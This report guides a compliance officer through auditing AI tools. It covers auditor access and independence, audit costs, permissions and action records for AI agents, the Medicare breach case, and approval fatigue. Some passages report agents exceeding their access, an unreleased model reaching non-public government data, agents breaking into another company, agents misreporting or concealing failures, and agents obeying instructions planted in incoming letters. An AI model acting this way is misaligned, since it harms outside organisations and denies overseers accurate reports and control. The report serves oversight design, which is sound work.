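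The access an auditor needs depends on the claim she is checking. Documents and a demonstration are often enough to check a stated purpose. She needs to run the system to find out whether a score changes with the applicant's name, and she needs data on individual cases to calculate error rates for different groups. She will rarely learn how staff work around a tool unless she talks to them without their manager in the room. A contract that promises "full cooperation with audits" doesn't specify any of this, so the compliance officer should list the four kinds of access separately.

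New York's rules are too vague. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, observe that the rules leave the auditor to decide how to access the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. Most employers rent their tools, and Wright and colleagues note that neither the employer nor its auditor typically has direct access to the vendor's training data or the workings of the software. The city can regulate employers within its limits, but not a software company based elsewhere.

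Vendors have fair reasons to protect source code and personal data, but those reasons don't apply to letting an auditor interview a caseworker or watch her change a rank. This access is the most useful for checking a claim about human oversight and also the least sensitive, so a vendor refusing it should count against the claim.

Lam and colleagues describe "opinion shopping", in which a company looks for the auditor most likely to approve its system. Strict auditors then lose customers to lenient ones, which gives auditors a reason to meet only the minimum rules on independence. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) compares audits in finance, health care, environmental protection and other fields, and finds that independence depends on details such as who selects the auditor, who pays, and whether auditors must rotate. It also considers how companies may ignore an audit's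 findings or advertise them selectively. The facial recognition company Clearview AI, for example, claimed to be "100% accurate" under a method it attributed to the American Civil Liberties Union, but that claim was irrelevant to the lawsuits over how it obtained people's photographs.

An experiment with pollution audits shows that how auditors are chosen, paid and checked can affect what they report. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories had long hired and paid the firms that audited their pollution. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan reported in 2013 on a trial with 473 factories, in which some kept this arrangement and others received a randomly assigned auditor. A central fund paid the assigned auditors, and other engineers rechecked some of their readings. Auditors under the old arrangement tended to report pollution just below the legal limit when it was higher. The assigned auditors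 reported more truthfully, and their factories then polluted less. Because the trial changed selection, payment and rechecking together, it doesn't show which had the most effect. Measuring smoke is also easier than judging whether a caseworker's involvement was meaningful, so an AI auditor has more room to please a client.

There is also evidence for lighter review. Marino and colleagues cite estimates that a compliance assessment can take two and a half days and cost €7,500 per system, or up to 17% of an AI project's total cost, which hurts small companies most. Compulsory audits can also drive organisations away from useful tools. According to Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024), some New York employers stopped using hiring software because of the city's AI hiring law, even though the city had not yet penalised anyone. Applicants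 don't necessarily benefit, because the recruiters who assess them instead have their own biases, which no law requires employers to measure or disclose.

The cost argument is a good reason to audit fewer systems, but not to let the audited organisation choose a friendly auditor or to accept documents alone for a tool that decides who gets housing benefit. In the city with 72 AI tools, auditing all of them at €7,500 each would cost €540,000. Only twelve need a full review, and spending twice as much on each of those would cost €180,000. The extra €7,500 per audit could pay for interviews and blind re-decisions.

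Employers can avoid lawsuits over a poor ratio by not publishing it, which puts honest employers at a disadvantage. Gerchick and colleagues propose that employers submit every audit to the enforcement agency, which would publish them in one place and keep the old versions. That would make a missing report easier to notice, but employers could still claim that the law doesn't cover them. A city could close that gap by requiring every large employer to file a yearly statement, even if it uses no such tool, and treating failure to file as a violation. It could also limit the penalties for an employer that reports a bad result and fixes the cause within a set time, but applicants already harmed by the tool should keep their right to sue.

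For the housing tool, the city's audit office could select the auditor, and the city could pay a fee that doesn't depend on the result. A second team could redo one or two of the twelve audits each year, without telling the first auditors in advance which ones.

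## What changes when the system is an AI agent that acts by itself?

The housing department's ranking tool gives one output for each application, and a person or another program decides what happens next. An AI agent, usually built on a language model, pursues a goal by choosing each step itself and carrying it out in other software.

Suppose the department gives an agent access to its inbox, its records and its payment system. Mrs Doyle, a tenant, writes that she has moved. The agent finds her file, reads the attached lease, changes her address, works out her new allowance, replaces her old landlord's bank details with the new landlord's, pays the new landlord €640, and emails both landlords. That takes 14 steps, but a nearly identical letter might take nine or thirty, because the agent picks each step after seeing the result of the one before.

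The vendor might describe the agent's purpose as "handles correspondence about housing benefit and keeps records up to date". That would be true, but it would also be true of an agent that only drafts replies for a caseworker to send. The compliance officer couldn't learn from this description that the agent can redirect money, or that it might email the old landlord a question that reveals Mrs Doyle's new address.

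A final sign-off comes too late. By the time a supervisor approves a summary at five o'clock, the new landlord has the money and the old one has read the email. The agent also wrote that summary itself. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) cites research in which agents gave misleading accounts of their behaviour or concealed failures. It adds that testing beforehand can't cover everything, because nobody can list all the sequences of actions a flexible agent might choose.

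### Permissions and action records

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) sets three conditions for every consequential action. Someone must be able to trace it to a person, it must stay within what that person delegated, and people must be able to contest it afterwards. The paper reviewed 89 sources and found few documented deployments that reliably meet all three. It recommends checking authority each time an agent calls a tool, because a login granted at the start of the day is too broad a check. A tool here means any software function that reads, changes or sends something outside the model.

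For the department's agent, the compliance officer needs six facts that the ranking tool's file would not contain.

| Fact | A useful answer | How she could check it |
|---|---|---|
| Tools and accounts it can reach | It reads the benefits inbox, edits the tenancy fields and submits payments, all under its own login | Compare the login's permissions with the vendor's list |
| Limits on each | At most €900 per payment and €20,000 a day | Instruct a test copy to pay €901 |
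| Actions that wait for approval | Payments and changes to bank details | Search the log for any that went through without one |
| Actions nobody can undo | Emails, and payments after the six o'clock bank run | Try to reverse one of each kind on a test copy |
| Who hears when it exceeds its scope | The duty manager within 15 minutes | Trigger a blocked action and see who phones |
| Record of actions | Each tool call, with the time, the old and new values, the approval and the result | Trace one payment back to the message that started it |

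A limit on each action doesn't limit the total. With only the €900 limit on each payment, the agent could send €9,000 in ten payments. Permissions that are safe separately can also be dangerous in combination, as when an agent may both read confidential files and email strangers. Surapani and colleagues name limiting combined effects and enforcing the rules while the agent runs as the two main unsolved problems in this field.

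The login that made a payment doesn't show whether anyone authorised it. For example, a caseworker who isn't allowed to open fraud files could ask an agent whose login can open them to do so. Strangers can also write to the inbox the agent reads. If a letter contains an instruction, the agent may follow it even though the sender has no authority over the department. The record therefore has to show who set the task and which message or document led to each action.

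An ordinary output log would show "€640 paid to landlord". An action record would show that the agent had replaced the bank details two minutes earlier, and which attachment it had relied on. The record should come from the software that carries out the actions, since Ghanem and Al-Bander give an agent's own account their lowest grade. It should also include attempts that the software blocked, because a reviewer would want to know if the agent had tried forty times to open the fraud files.

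The list of tools can also grow after she approves it. Surapani and colleagues cite a study that found 177,436 publicly available agent tools created between November 2024 and February 2026, with a rising share that take actions. She should date the list and require a new review whenever a tool is added.

### Linked agents under the EU's draft guidelines

The department could divide the work among three agents, one that sorts messages, one that edits records and one that calculates and makes payments. The European Commission's draft assesses linked agents that together serve a high-risk purpose as a single system, so all three would very probably be high-risk, including the one that only sorts messages.

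Paragraph 90 of the draft goes further. It withholds the exemptions from a component that belongs to "complex interconnected systems, such as agentic AI systems", without mentioning a high-risk purpose there. Read literally, this conflicts with paragraph 76, which keeps the exemption for functions that are genuinely separable. The wording may be a drafting error, since paragraph 90 also cites paragraph 72, which is about a different subject. A vendor whose mail-sorting agent depends on the exemption can't be sure of it until the Commission adopts a final text.

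Neither the draft's general principles nor its rules on exemptions call for a separate document for agents. The provider still has the ordinary duty to describe a system's functions and intended use unambiguously. For three linked agents, that should mean one statement of what they do together, including what each passes to the next. Separate descriptions of each agent's modest task, even if accurate, would leave out the decision about Mrs Doyle's money.

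An agent can also gain abilities after its provider has classified it. If the department buys an agent to sort mail and then connects it to the payment system, the provider's paperwork will no longer describe the system in use, and the department may have taken on the provider's duties.

### Ninety-two days in the Medicare case

A good record is of little use if nobody reads it or tells the people affected. In June 2026 an unreleased OpenAI model gained access to non-public data in an Australian government portal for statistics on Medicare, the national health insurance scheme. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) reports that OpenAI said the model reached no personal health records. The government later released almost 100 pages of emails and text messages. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* uses them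 to reconstruct the dates, in Australian time.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Days since the access |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June (18 June in the US) | The model gained access during internal training and evaluation | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare | 83 |
| 11 September | The agency's staff saw the email | 84 |
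| 19 September | The Prime Minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute heard of it | 92 |

The three long gaps have different causes. OpenAI's records showed the access, but its staff found it only when they reviewed earlier training and evaluation runs. IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026) reports that this review began after the July incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI then took 29 days to tell the agency. The final delay, of nine days, was the Australian government's, and it began with an email to an address meant for tip-offs from the public.

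OpenAI apologised on 28 September in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026). At a parliamentary hearing on 6 October, its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, said the company had wanted to understand more of the facts before telling anyone. According to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*, he said it had learned it was better to tell people even with partial information. He also agreed that the breach "might not have been discovered" without OpenAI's email. Australia is considering compulsory reporting of such incidents, and OpenAI told the inquiry it would welcome the requirement.

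The model was experimental and lacked the full safeguards of OpenAI's public products, so the case doesn't show how often released agents exceed their scope. It does show that an agent can affect an organisation that never bought it and has no contract with whoever runs it. The compliance officer should therefore ask for maximum times between an action and its discovery, and between discovery and notice. The plan should also name who will phone an outside organisation, because an email to a general inbox may go unread until the next daily check.

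### How often people approve what an agent asks

Many agents ask the user for permission before certain actions. Approval fatigue sets in when people answer so many of these requests that they stop paying close attention to what they approve. In *Claude Code auto mode*, a post of March 2026, Anthropic reported that users of Claude Code, its agent for writing and running software, approved 93% of permission requests.

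That figure doesn't prove fatigue. A user who read every request carefully would also approve 93% if 93% of the requests were fine. The figure leaves out how many of the approved actions were harmful, how long people looked at each request, and what the agent did under permissions that users had granted in advance. It also describes people writing software, who can usually undo a bad edit, whereas the department can't recall an email. Anthropic published the figure while introducing a feature that lets a program decide many of the requests, so it had a reason to stress how seldom people refuse.

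A month earlier, Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* had reported figures on interruptions. New users let Claude Code run without asking for permission in about 20% of sessions, and users with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. But the experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. A turn is the agent's work between two messages from the user. Experienced users seem to approve fewer individual steps and instead watch the work and intervene.

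This may be a sensible way to oversee an agent, but the data can't show whether users interrupted at the right moments. People also interrupt to add a detail they forgot, and the figures leave out harmful actions that nobody stopped. Users who stay for 750 sessions may have been more skilled, or had different projects, from the start.

The department has to collect its own numbers. If one request in 500 is harmful and an overseer answers 50 a day, she sees a harmful one about every ten working days, and people are bad at noticing things that rare. The compliance officer can ask for the monthly approval rate and typical time per request. If the approval rate stays at 93% while the time falls from twenty seconds to two, the officer has reason to suspect fatigue. To measure what share of harmful requests the overseer catches, the officer still has to plant some.

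### Do agents wear down the people who oversee them?

In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described an irony of automation, in which operators get less practice as machines do more, but must still handle the rare and difficult cases that need the most skill. Mitchell and colleagues argue that agents make this worse, which they sum up as "oversight degrades the overseer". A user who hands over a task stops gathering evidence and weighing alternatives herself, loses track of what is going on, and in time loses some of the skill she needs to judge the work. Meanwhile, the agent produces plans, reasoning and tool calls faster than she can read them.

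Some of the evidence Mitchell and colleagues cite comes from software, where experienced developers assumed that an agent would follow its plan and that code was correct if it passed its tests. They also cite early findings of weaker brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model, and programmers' complaints that supervising agents is dull. The loss of skill that researchers measured among colonoscopy doctors in Poland supports the same conclusion. But this evidence mostly concerns people who let a machine do part of their own task, and writing an essay is quite different from checking a payment. Mitchell and colleagues ask for more research across different workplaces. The evidence doesn't fully support the slogan, since a caseworker who checks the agent's payments in the morning and decides applications by hand in the afternoon might keep her skill.

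They also describe a possible feedback loop. Developers often train and evaluate their systems on users' reactions. If a tired overseer approves a confident, easily skimmed plan and the developer counts the approval as a success, later versions will produce more plans like it. The compliance officer can ask the vendor whether it trains on her staff's approvals and, if it does, prohibit this in the contract.

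Mitchell and colleagues sort their remedies into six groups:

- **Friction.** The overseer records her own decision before she sees the agent's, or must answer a question such as what evidence would change her mind.
- **Fewer and better approvals.** The agent finishes a logical unit of work and shows all the changes together, and software checks whatever needs no judgement.
- **Monitoring of oversight.** The organisation watches for shrinking review times and rarer disagreement, and plants known errors.
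- **Training and practice.** Overseers regularly do the underlying work without the agent.
- **Scheduling.** They take breaks, rotate between tasks and share long shifts.
- **Role design.** The overseer knows the subject, gains nothing from approving, and has no output target that punishes scrutiny.

They would combine several of these, some of which are new proposals that still need testing. They concede that monitoring overseers is a form of workplace surveillance, and that a measure can lose its meaning once people work to meet it. Users may also dislike systems that make them rely less on AI. Friction also takes time. Writing down an independent answer is reasonable for ten cases a day but impossible for three thousand, so an office can add friction only if it first cuts the number of approvals.

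One objection that Mitchell and colleagues answer is that the effects are modest and people will adapt, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns documents for the user to judge, while an agent takes actions that the user must authorise as the plan unfolds. They also argue that agents improve too fast for people to catch up. This argument is weaker because it explains why adaptation might lag but doesn't show that it does. Anthropic's interruption figures suggest that users do change their habits, but not that they catch more errors.

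They argue that better explanations and logs are necessary but insufficient. An explanation can be wrong or can make people trust the agent more than they should, and a better interface can't make up for shifts that are too long or an overseer who doesn't know the subject.

The remaining objection is that oversight will become unnecessary once developers train agents to act reliably as people intend. Mitchell and colleagues answer that this assumes advances nobody has yet demonstrated, and that the rules require oversight now. They add that training on users' preferences depends on the judgement of users, who tend to favour fluent and agreeable answers. A reviewer can accept this reply without predicting whether those advances will happen, because she has to judge the agent the department wants to use this year.

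### Approving every step, approving some, or watching

The department could have an overseer approve every step, approve only the consequential ones, or monitor the agent and stop it if necessary. A reviewer needs different evidence for each arrangement.

| Arrangement | Evidence the reviewer needs | A finding against it |
|---|---|---|
| Approval of every step | Requests per overseer per hour, time spent on each, and the share of planted bad requests that overseers refuse | Overseers approve most requests within two seconds |
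| Approval of consequential steps | The list of steps that wait, the reason for leaving out the others, and the material the approver sees | A payment went to an account that the agent had entered without approval |
| Monitoring with a power to stop | Measured times from a fault to its discovery and from discovery to the stop, limits that the software enforces, and proof that staff can reverse the actions | The overseer learns of a fault from a tenant |

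If an agent handles 200 messages a day, with an average of 15 steps each, an overseer who must approve every step would get 3,000 requests a day. At twenty seconds each, these would take almost 17 hours. Most would be for harmless steps such as opening a file, and the overseer would soon start approving requests without checking them. Approving every step makes sense for a very small number of cases or for the first days of a trial, when staff are finding out which steps matter.

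If only payments and changes to bank details wait for approval, there might be 60 requests a day. At six minutes each, they would take one person six hours. The list of actions that need approval must include the earlier steps that determine the consequential ones. If the department lets the agent change bank details freely and holds only the payments, the approver will compare each payment with a record that the agent has just rewritten, and the two will match. The approver's screen should also show the lease that the tenant sent, so that she doesn't depend on the agent's summary of it.

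Monitoring puts a person on the loop, and the harm she can prevent depends on how quickly she notices and stops a fault. At 60 payments in an eight-hour day, the agent sends one every eight minutes. If she takes forty minutes to stop it, it will have sent five payments, worth at most €4,500 under the €900 limit. But a faulty agent may send payments faster than usual, so the only firm limit on the loss is the €20,000 daily limit, provided that the payment software enforces it and the agent can't change it. No such limit applies to the harm from emails, and nobody can take back the one that told the old landlord where Mrs Doyle lives.

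The department should probably combine the last two arrangements. The agent could read files and draft replies under monitoring, but would need a person's approval for payments, bank details and emails to third parties. If staff later want to drop one of these approvals, the reviewer can have experts who haven't seen the overseer's decisions recheck 300 randomly chosen actions of that kind. If they find no errors, she can be about 95% confident that the agent gets fewer than one in a hundred wrong. She should then decide whether one error in a hundred is acceptable for that kind of action. If the approval is dropped, she should restore it whenever the vendor replaces the model.
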